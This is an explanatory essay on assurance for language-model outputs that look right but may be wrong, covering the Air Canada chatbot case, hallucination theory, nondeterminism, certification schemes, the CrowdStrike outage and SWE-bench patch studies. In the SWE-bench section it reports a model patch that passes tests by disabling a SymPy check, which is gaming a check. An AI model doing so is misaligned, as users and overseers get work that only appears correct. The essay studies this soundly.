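# Assurance for model outputs that are plausible but not guaranteed

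## What does assurance mean, and what is a plausible output?

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a claim about a system is true. Engineers practise it where failure is expensive or deadly. Before an airliner carries passengers, for example, someone has to show why other people should believe that its controls will work. The US standards agency NIST similarly defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim "has been or will be achieved". *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) explains that people want the claim to be true, but nobody has direct access to its truth. Confidence is the next best thing, and it is rational only when there are reasons for it.

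Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make those reasons harder to supply because they produce fluent text on almost any question, and a wrong answer can look just like a right one. A small dispute over an airline ticket shows what can happen as a result, although the software involved was probably not a language model.

### A refund that did not exist

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund well within the 90 days. The airline refused because it did not grant bereavement fares after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with the correct policy.

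In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or the chatbot.

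The tribunal heard no evidence on how the chatbot worked, and an airline spokesperson said that its development predated generative AI, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Some news outlets still reported the case as one about artificial intelligence. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that the bot was rule-based and had an inaccurate or outdated script. If so, the refund policy came from a line that a person wrote or forgot to change, not from a model, and a person could find and correct that line.

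Suppose an airline replaces the script with a language model that answers 50,000 refund questions a month. The model writes each reply afresh, so there is no longer a scripted line to find. Most replies will be right, and the airline wants to know what it can responsibly claim about the rest.

Trust does not settle this, because it is an attitude people can hold with or without grounds. Moffatt trusted the airline's chatbot, and the tribunal found that reasonable, since customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. But the airline had no good basis for believing the chatbot's reply.

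Accuracy, the share of outputs that are right in some set of cases, comes closer. If the assistant gets 990 of 1,000 test questions right, that is evidence, but it leaves open whether the questions resembled the ones customers ask and who decided which answers were right. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, welcome recent improvements in the reliability of AI but deny that they amount to assurance, which needs a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound. Their example is one failure in a million demands, which for the refund assistant would mean one bad answer every 20 months. An airline could reasonably accept a much higher failure rate, but it would have to state that rate and justify it.

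Safety is also distinct from assurance. It is a property of the system in its surroundings, roughly the absence of unacceptable harm, and a system can be safe by luck even if nobody has grounds to believe it is safe. Assurance can also concern claims that have little to do with safety, such as how quickly the assistant replies.

### Claims, specifications and oracles

In assurance, a claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "No more than one refund answer in a thousand misstates the policy in force." "The assistant is reliable" is too vague to qualify. Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, complaint records or a review of the policy documents. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the test questions were drawn at random from real ones. Engineers often set out the claim, evidence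 and argument in a structured document called an assurance case.

Between the airline's wishes and the running software stands the specification, a statement of what the system must do, exact enough to judge an output against. Rushby breaks the overall goal into four claims:

1. The requirements capture what the customer intends.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
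4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

Work on the first two is validation, which means checking whether this is the right system to build. Work on the last two is verification, which means checking whether the builders have built it correctly. Verification compares documents and programs with one another, and part of it can be formal and automatic. Validation has to compare a document with what people want, or with how the world is, and a proof cannot establish that they match.

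A system can pass verification and fail validation. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells an old example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A computer controlling a chemical reactor was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve. The engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant software values such as the valve setting. The program followed the programmers' reading of the rule and left the valve open, and the reactor overheated.

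Shaw concludes that assurance should establish fitness for purpose, meaning that the system is good enough for the actual need, and that much of this need is never written down. The stakes are lower for refunds than for reactors, but a refund system's specification can also leave out part of the need. It might require every reply to agree with the published policy. A reply could match that policy word for word and still fail to tell a customer flying tonight that the claim must be made before the flight.

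Judging a reply requires a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is right. It may be a stored reference answer, a program, a person or another model. For some tasks a good oracle is easy to build. A few lines of code can check whether a list of numbers is in order. For refund answers, the obvious oracle is an employee with the policy manual, who is slow and sometimes mistaken. In Moffatt's case, the first explicit admission in the record that the chatbot's words were misleading came from an airline representative almost three months after the first ticket purchase.

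### How a model comes to produce plausible text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate step, called sampling, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a very large collection of text. Pretraining never checks whether a sentence is true, so the model gives a sentence high probability to the extent that it resembles the text in the collection, whether the sentence is true or false.

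Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a theorem. They take the set of all plausible texts and split it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. They then use the model as a classifier: if it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, the text counts as valid. The test items are half valid texts from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. Write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share of items that this classifier gets wrong, and err for the probability that the model generates an error. Then

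err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and their real share of the training distribution. Suppose the classifier fails on 10% of items and both corrections are small. Then at least about 20% of what the model generates is wrong, even if the training text contained no errors.

The size of err_iiv depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three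 different wrong dates in three attempts. A refund deadline is like a birthday because nothing in the rest of the language implies that it is 90 days rather than 30.

The theorem concerns pretraining, though, so it doesn't mean the refund assistant is bound to make such errors. Later training reduces them, and a model that has learned to decline when unsure is no longer calibrated in the relevant sense, so δ grows and the bound weakens. The developers can also supply the current policy with every question. This helps a good deal, but *AI Assurance*, a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), explains that the search step can still fetch the wrong document, or the model can depart from the right one.

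A plausible output is one that looks right to a reader or passes whatever checks someone applies to it, whether or not it is correct. Most plausible outputs of a good model are correct. Whether an output counts as plausible depends on who is observing it and what they have established so far. Tang and Böhme (2025), in *Empirical Computation*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, to sort lists of numbers. With 50 numbers, it succeeded about half the time. Some of the incorrect outputs were missing numbers from the original list or contained new ones. A reader skimming such a list could see nothing wrong, while a program comparing it with the input would reject it.

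### Repeatable, understood, guaranteed

Shaw points out that software engineers have long dealt with nondeterminism, and she argues that the statistical basis of language models is a different sort of problem. Badagi and colleagues instead treat nondeterminism as the central reason AI systems need a new kind of assurance, because conventional testing assumes that the same input gives the same output. Shaw has the stronger argument, and distinguishing three properties shows why.

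A system is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is understood if people can explain its behaviour from its design well enough to predict what it will do in cases they have not tried. An output is guaranteed in some respect if a claim about it must hold whenever stated assumptions hold. The claim may be absolute or probabilistic.

Repeatability is mostly an engineering matter. When the sampling temperature is set to zero, a model always picks the most probable token, which should remove the randomness. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round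 when they add, so the order of additions affects the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with traffic, changes that order. After Horace He rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the usual one.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another source of variation, the reuse of stored computation, and cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

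A repeatable model is useful, if only because engineers can reproduce its failures. But the 1,000 identical texts are no more credible than the 80 varied ones, because if the most probable token had led to a false birthplace, all 1,000 would have contained it. The repair explains why the texts diverged at the 103rd token, but not why the model favours Queens. Bloomfield and Rushby regard that second kind of understanding as infeasible at present, because developers arrive at a model's inner workings by experiment over training examples, not from a design they could consult.

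By contrast, the Miller–Rabin primality test relies on chance and still carries a guarantee. To test an odd number n greater than 3, it writes n − 1 as 2^s × d with d odd, picks a random base a between 2 and n − 2, and computes the remainder of a^d on division by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. Otherwise, the test squares the remainder up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder on division by n each time, and n passes if n − 1 appears. If n − 1 never appears, n is certainly composite.

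A prime passes every round, but a composite can also pass with some bases. For example, 221, which is 13 × 17, passes with base 174 and fails with base 137. Any odd composite passes with at most a quarter of the bases, so the probability that it passes k rounds with independent random bases is at most 4^−k. For ten rounds, that is less than one in a million. This bound holds even though two runs on the same number may disagree.

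| System | Repeatable | Understood | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program with a correctness proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, absolutely |
| Miller–Rabin with random bases | No | Yes | Yes, with a stated probability |
| Scripted chatbot with an outdated script | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model at temperature zero, fixed arithmetic | Yes | No | No |
| Language model in ordinary service | No | No | No |

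For the chatbot and the two language models, the last column refers to the claim that a reply states the policy in force.

Shaw describes the results of generative AI with Leslie Valiant's phrase "probably approximately correct". In Valiant's theory of learning, the phrase refers to a limit on the error rate and a probability that the limit holds, assuming future cases come from the same source as the training cases. Shaw's use of the phrase is a little generous, because nobody has derived either number for a refund assistant.

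Asking the assistant the same question ten times does not provide the assurance that repeating Miller–Rabin does. Repetition works for Miller–Rabin because each round has at most a one-quarter chance of missing a composite, and that limit holds for every odd composite. There is no such limit for refund questions. On some questions the wrong answer may be the likeliest one, and then ten replies will mostly agree on it. Kalai and colleagues tested a modest form of repetition on four leading models, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, compared its answers and withheld them if they conflicted. This reduced the number of wrong answers, but also the number of right ones. The test measured an improvement on one set of questions, but it did not establish a limit on the chance that two matching answers are both wrong.

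## How well do yes-or-no verdicts fit ordinary software?

People who depend on software seldom see a stated bound like the one for Miller–Rabin. They usually get a verdict, for instance that a program passed its tests or that a product holds a certificate.

Some verdicts are yes-or-no by nature. A program that checks formal proofs accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. An ordinary test runs a program on a chosen input and checks whether the output matches the expected one. Certification is less clear-cut, because the evidence about a product usually comes in degrees and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

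A yes-or-no verdict can hide uncertainty in the measurement behind it. Under the testing company TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2022), a since-replaced policy on reporting laboratory results, a result below the limit was a "Pass", and the company left measurement uncertainty out of both the decision and the report. If the limit were 10 volts, a reading of 9.9 would pass even if the instrument could be off by 0.3.

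### Why people want a verdict

Somebody still has to decide what passes, because the decisions that depend on that verdict are often yes-or-no themselves. An aircraft, for example, either enters service or stays on the ground. A contract can make payment conditional on a certificate much more easily than on a statement that someone was fairly confident, and an auditor can check years later that the certificate existed and who signed it.

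A verdict also saves other people from repeating an assessment. The consultancy Gofore (2025) describes how manufacturers reuse components built to the safety standard IEC 61508 in several industries, often after an outside body has assessed them. Security certificates have a similar purpose. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, quotes the Common Criteria's aim of "comparability between the results of independent security evaluations". Without comparable results, a buyer would have to evaluate every product again.

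A careful authority also limits what its verdict covers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings and not in its code. The same autopilot program, for example, could be safe in one airplane and dangerous in another.

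### The grades beneath the verdict

Even within one evaluation, a pass can rest on very different amounts of work. The evaluation manual that accompanies the Common Criteria, the security standard Persson describes, gives exact meanings to ordinary verbs. An evaluator who "checks" something reaches a verdict by simple comparison, which takes no expertise, while one who "examines" it uses expert analysis. To "demonstrate" is to reach a conclusion by an analysis less rigorous than a proof, and "prove" means formal analysis in the mathematical sense.

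The Common Criteria standard (2022) builds these differences into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The vendor first writes a security target, which identifies the product and the security functions it is supposed to provide. The level determines how closely an independent evaluator examines those functions. At EAL1 the evaluator tests the finished product against its specification, reads the user guidance and searches public sources for known weaknesses, none of which requires the developer's help. From EAL2 up, the developer must supply design information and test results. EAL4 adds an examination of part of the implementation and is probably the highest level a vendor can afford to reach with an existing product line. At EAL7 the evaluator works from formal descriptions of the design and repeats all the developer's tests.

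A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) gives buyers better grounds for believing claims about a product's security. It does not necessarily mean that the product has more security functions or can withstand stronger attackers. At both EAL6 and EAL7, the evaluator checks for resistance to attackers with "high attack potential", and EAL7 mainly adds more formal analysis and more complete testing. ISO published the newest edition of the part that contains the levels, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in April 2026. According to Common Criteria's *Publications*, the governments that run the scheme treat the levels as equivalent across versions.

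IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard. Its four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each set a failure rate that the function must stay below. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours. For a function that rarely has to act, the limits run from one failure in 10 demands at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

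Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware that wears out. A design mistake in software, however, causes the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur, so for software the standard prescribes methods of development and checking that become stricter as the level rises. A supplier who has followed the methods for level 3 can claim a "systematic capability" of 3 without measuring any failure rate. The coming third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), clarifies this distinction, which is easy to miss. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date of publication. Until then the 2010 edition applies.

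DO-178C, the 2011 guidance for software in civil aircraft, assigns software a level based on the consequences of failure. Software is level A if its failure could destroy the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover progressively milder consequences, and level E covers software with no effect on safety. The level determines how much the developer must show. At level C, for example, the tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

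| Scheme | Levels, lowest to highest | What the level grades |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | EAL1 to EAL7 | Depth of scrutiny |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Failure rate that the safety function must stay below |
| DO-178C | E to A | Severity of the consequences if the software fails |

"Level 4" therefore has no meaning outside its own scheme. An EAL4 certificate includes no failure rate, and DO-178C doesn't attach failure rates to its levels. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that levels C and D of DO-178C and SILs 1 to 3 can support failure rates between about one in a thousand and one in a million, but they call these allocations speculative.

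### How conventional software earns a pass

For critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks, based on a proposal for certifying future civil aircraft in the United States. Intent covers the step from requirements to specification, and correctness covers the step from specification to implementation, as in Rushby's list of claims. The third task, innocuity, is not in that list. It involves showing that anything in the implementation that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect.

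Suppose an airline writes a program, with no language model in it, to decide whether a refund claim is in time. The requirement is that customers have 90 days from the issue of the ticket. The specification tells the program to subtract the issue date from the claim date, using the dates at the airline's head office, and to accept the claim if the difference is at most 90 days.

To check intent, a reviewer asks whether counting days by the head-office calendar gives a customer in Sydney the full 90 days. To check correctness, the reviewer reads the few lines that compare the dates and runs tests for days 89, 90 and 91. To check innocuity, the reviewer examines the program's date library. The program needs only one function from the library but includes all of it, and another part might contact an outside server.

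The reviewer can learn a lot from three tests because they have read the code. The code treats day 5 just as it treats day 50, so there is little point in testing both. Someone who had seen only the three results would have no reason to assume that the code treats the two days alike. Bloomfield and Rushby make understanding of the design central to assurance for that reason, and because tests alone could never show that a system meets the limit aviation sets, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

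Aviation's record suggests that the approach works. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Verification consists mostly of code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. It is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

The same authors trace all modern aircraft failures attributable to this engineering process to the requirements instead. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, cite a National Academies study in which bugs caused only 3% of software accidents, and poorly understood requirements and usability problems caused the rest. They also describe Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a wet runway in 1993, killing two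 people. The software allowed reverse thrust only when the wheels were turning above a certain speed, on the assumption that they would be after landing, but the wheels aquaplaned and turned too slowly.

The chemical reactor from the previous section failed in a similar way. *Software System Safety* (Leveson, 2004) uses it as an example of an accident in which every component worked, including the valve and the computer. A reviewer who shared the programmers' understanding of "controlled variables" would have compared the program with its specification and rightly judged it correct. The mistake concerned intent, and finding it required asking whether freezing the valve setting would also hold the temperature and pressure steady, which takes knowledge of chemistry as well as code.

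### A file that passed every check

Verdicts can also mislead when the requirements are clear. Security software from CrowdStrike was not supposed to crash customers' computers, but on 19 July 2024 it crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. These were under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. Shaw cites an estimate of more than five billion dollars in damage.

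CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, to watch for attacks. A serious error there stops the whole machine. The program on each computer, called a sensor, changes only with a new release. Between releases, the company sends small files with new patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies these files as configuration data, not code.

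A sensor release in February 2024 introduced a new type of pattern. The file defining it listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up a value there. One of the new patterns that went out on 19 July had something other than a wildcard in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

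By then the software and its files had been through several checks.

| Check | Verdict | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, 12 fixed cases | Pass | Every case had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the new pattern type | Pass | The test pattern matched any value |
| Microsoft's hardware-lab certification | Certified | It covered the sensor with the files current at the time |
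| Validation of the July file | Pass | The validator compared the file with the definition (21 fields), not with the running code (20) |

Only the last of these verdicts was wrong about what it covered, and CrowdStrike attributes that mistake to a logic error in the validator. The tests did pass, and the sensor did meet Microsoft's requirements. The trouble came from treating a few narrow verdicts as collective proof that the next file would be safe. Shaw draws the more specific lesson that developers depend on data as much as on code but validate data less often. In her summary, the company's first explanation was essentially that it had validated the code in February and had merely released some data the night before.

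### Good enough, and for what

Shaw thinks cases like this expose a mistaken ideal. Software engineering grew out of logic, and many practitioners still feel that with enough information they could reason their way to a correct program. In practice they rarely have the information or the money. So they "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's term for working until the result is good enough and then stopping.

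Shaw does not regard this as a failing. Preventing every error often costs more than handling the errors that occur, and some errors are so minor that users can ignore them. A practical system needs "sufficient correctness", and how much is sufficient depends on the consequence of failure and the degree of automation, by which she means how unlikely it is that a person will notice a problem in time and step in. As either increases, the developers should demand more confidence.

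If the refund assistant only drafts replies for an employee to read and correct, a fairly high error rate may be tolerable. If it sends the replies itself, customers will act on them, and nobody at the airline will notice a mistake until someone complains. If it can also pay out refunds, it could repeat a single misunderstanding thousands of times overnight. The model might be identical in all three arrangements. Shaw warns that successful products tend to acquire new responsibilities in this way, so a level of confidence that was adequate at launch can become inadequate without any change to the software.

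Developers who settle for good enough therefore have to choose the properties that matter for the application, decide how much confidence each one needs and find an affordable way to get it. Shaw would record the results for each property, in what she calls credentials, instead of giving one verdict on the whole program.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment, but they correct her account's suggestion that developers can raise confidence by degrees. They argue that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude greater than everyday systems do, and that developers need different methods of development and justification to reach it, because trying harder with everyday methods won't be enough. If an airline lets its assistant pay refunds, its old evidence may therefore be inadequate for the new job, even if the developers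 collect much more of the same kind.

### The case for strict correctness

Proposals to relax correctness have met fierce resistance before. The computer scientist Martin Rinard worked on keeping programs running despite errors, sometimes by making up missing values. According to yuxili's blog post *Does correctness still matter?*, an anonymous reviewer called the idea "an abomination" that would probably bring on a new dark age. Rinard later won a major award for this research. Still, the case against relaxing correctness is stronger than the reviewer's language suggests.

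Proof works for a small component with an exact specification. The CrowdStrike sensor could have had such a specification for at least one property, that it never reads past the end of its input list. The meaning of that property is clear without consulting customers or studying the world. A proof would have to cover every possible pattern file, including those not yet written in February. The attempt would have failed where the code didn't check the list's length, revealing a defect that twelve test cases with wildcards could not.

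Proof is not practical for all software. The Common Criteria restrict the practical use of EAL7 to products with "tightly focused security functionality" that suits formal analysis. But engineers can reduce how much of a system needs the most demanding scrutiny. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual practice of separating the parts that control hazards from the rest of the system and keeping those parts small and simple.

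A lower standard can also lead to neglect. "Good enough" means little until somebody writes down what it requires, and that person may also be paying for the extra tests. CrowdStrike selected its 12 cases as representative of how customers would use the software, so in a sense it had already judged them sufficient. By Shaw's criteria that judgment was poor, because the sensor ran automatically and a failure would have severe consequences. Her framework could have exposed this only if someone had applied it honestly beforehand. A flat rule against reading past the end of a list is harder to negotiate when a deadline is near.

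If bugs cause only 3% of software accidents, that may be partly because developers of dangerous systems work so hard to remove them, so the figure doesn't show that they could safely relax. The aviation record supports strict checking for the same reason, but it is weaker evidence for formal proof, which the industry has hardly used.

None of this would have saved the reactor, because a valid proof would have shown only that the program obeyed the programmers' version of the rule. Strict correctness makes the most sense for properties that people can state exactly and whose violation would be serious. Shaw is right that developers have to decide how much confidence is enough for the rest of what users need.

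CrowdStrike did some of each. Its build tools now check the number of fields in every pattern type, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. The company also releases new patterns to a small group of machines first and waits before sending them to the rest, in case something gets past the checks again.

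## What goes missing when outputs are judged by plausibility?

After the crashes of July 2024, CrowdStrike's engineers knew that something was wrong, could reproduce it and could trace it to a list that was one value too short. An airline whose refund assistant runs on a language model may have none of these advantages. Most people check a chatbot by reading some replies and passing those that look right. If an employee checks the assistant this way, six gaps remain, even if the employee is careful and knows the policy well.

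### Six gaps in judging a refund reply

The airline has a refund policy and a prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each customer's question, but it has no complete specification of a good reply. Badagi and colleagues call prompts behavioural specifications and sensibly want developers to store and retest them as they do code. But "answer refund questions helpfully and follow the policy" is not exact enough to judge a reply against, and some of what a good reply needs isn't written anywhere. Shaw recalls a chemical company that moved the monitoring of its plant into a central control room and gained less control than it expected, because experienced operators had been noticing trouble on their rounds from a new smell or a change of sound. An experienced refund agent may similarly know that some customers who write "my flight was cancelled" cancelled their own bookings.

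Even a request that seems exact can be ambiguous. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 post from a software security firm, describes a test in which three leading models translated a tiny function, which adds 1 to a whole number, from C to Python. All three produced the same translation, with no mention that the languages differ when the number is already the largest that C can store. Python returns a larger number, while C leaves the result undefined. Whether the translation is right depends on what the original programmer expected in that case, which can't be determined from the C code.

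A program also cannot check the assistant's reply by comparing it with a stored answer, because there are many acceptable ways to explain a 90-day deadline. Code allows less freedom than a letter to a customer, but the same problem arises. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 program fixes that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which differed in form from the developers' own.

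The airline therefore needs someone to judge what each reply means, and it has no test oracle that makes this easy. At three minutes per reply, reading all 50,000 replies in a month would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 full-time employees. A second model could read them faster, but the airline would then need to know how often that model was wrong.

A wrong reply also triggers no alarm, because it arrives on time, in good English and without a server error. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, points out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal. Complaints don't reliably reveal the errors either. A customer like Moffatt, who was promised too much, will discover the mistake when the airline refuses to pay. A customer who is wrongly told that no refund is available may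 go away without complaining, and the airline will never learn of the mistake.

Three tests were enough for the refund program without a model because the reviewer had read its code, but a prompted model has no such code to read. In another of their sorting experiments, Tang and Böhme gave GPT-3.5 Turbo numbers written out as words. It sorted 15 numbers correctly more than half the time in English but failed in all 50 attempts in Korean. Newer models may well handle both, but nobody could have calculated the Korean results from the English ones. Likewise, after a thousand good refund replies in English, the airline can still only guess how the model will reply to customers who write in Korean or ask about two tickets at once.

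Finally, evidence that replies are correct can go out of date. If the airline shortens its deadline from 90 days to 60, some replies that passed last month are now wrong. Badagi and colleagues warn that a provider can update a model without the customer's knowledge, and that a new prompt can improve most answers while making others worse. In ordinary software, a developer can often show that a change to the date calculation doesn't affect the seat map, but changing one sentence of a prompt could affect any reply.

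### Why the surviving errors look right

If reviewers made only random mistakes, the airline could make up for these gaps by having more reviewers read each reply. Suppose 1,000 of the month's 50,000 replies are wrong and each reviewer misses a fifth of the wrong replies they read. If the misses are random, perhaps because reviewers get tired, 200 errors remain after the first reading, 40 after the second and 8 after the third.

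Now suppose the 200 survived because they look right. They might give a deadline from an old version of the policy that everyone in the office remembers. The second and third reviewers will pass nearly all of them too, and the airline may even take the reviewers' agreement as confirmation.

Using approval to select replies makes this worse. Let r be the share of drafts that are right and m the share of wrong drafts that look right. If every right draft passes, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong is

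(1 − r)m / (r + (1 − r)m)

On an easy question, where 95% of drafts are right and the reviewer accepts 5% of the wrong ones, only about 0.3% of accepted drafts are wrong. On a hard question, where 2% of drafts are right, the same reviewer still catches 95% of the wrong drafts, but about 71% of accepted drafts are wrong. Generating more drafts until one passes makes it more likely that the customer gets an answer, but doesn't change the percentage of accepted drafts that are wrong.

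### Patches that pass and patches that are correct

Researchers in automated program repair have studied this problem for more than a decade. Their systems generate patches, or changes meant to fix a fault in a program, and test them. The researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests. A plausible patch can still be incorrect, because the tests cover only part of what the program has to do.

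*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), an early study, re-examined the patches reported for three systems. Most were not even plausible and had passed only because of errors in the test setup. The overwhelming majority were not correct. According to Wu and colleagues, one setup used the patched program itself to help determine whether it passed its tests.

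*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined the candidate patches available to two later systems. A fault typically had at most one correct patch, while incorrect patches that passed every test were often orders of magnitude more common. These are the conditions of the hard refund question, with a very small r. Wu and colleagues add that giving the systems more candidates could reduce the number of correct repairs if the systems stopped at an early patch that passed.

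Language models write much better patches than those systems did, but developers still judge the results mainly with tests. The widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the problem.

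Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 passing patches from three tools. When they ran all of each project's tests, not just the selected test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a model write new tests to find cases where a patch behaved differently from the human fix, and found such cases for 260 patches (29.6%).

One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics program that sometimes failed to create a point because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The model's patch turned off the check in the mode where this error occurred. This removed the false error, but in that mode the program now also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

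A difference from the human fix is not necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and estimated from this sample that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. They could not decide on the other 51, two-thirds of the sample. Even with the problem description, the human fix and a test showing exactly how the two patches differed, they could not tell what the program ought to do.

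In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests more aggressively. They had models write tests for code near each fix, and then write deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests. They added a test to catch each of these patches. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

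One of the benchmark's problems involved passing a database password to another program, which accepted only text. The human fix converted the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that lacked the conversion passed.

Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, which is probably too strong. Before their main evaluation, they found that some of their new tests, in 53 of the 500 tasks, required particular features of the human fix, and they revised or removed those tests. Wu and colleagues warn that the number of rejections still depends on assumptions in the revised tests.

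Tests that are too strict were also a problem in the original benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. For each of 286 suspicious tasks, five experienced engineers examined the description, the tests and the human solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. So even tests built by experts can accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and finding these errors takes a lot of expert time.

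A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, can also judge patches. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, along with 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Even after METR adjusted for this, about half of the model patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Relative to the human baseline, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests.

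METR's result roughly measures fitness for purpose, not the error rate, because maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor style. Style matters to a project because it has to maintain the code it accepts. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would usually revise the patch after comments.

These percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged, and no single one should be treated as the true rate of bad patches. They also come from models that are now a year or more old. But all three studies found faults in patches that had already passed their tests, and a better model does not by itself fix a test that never tries the relevant input.

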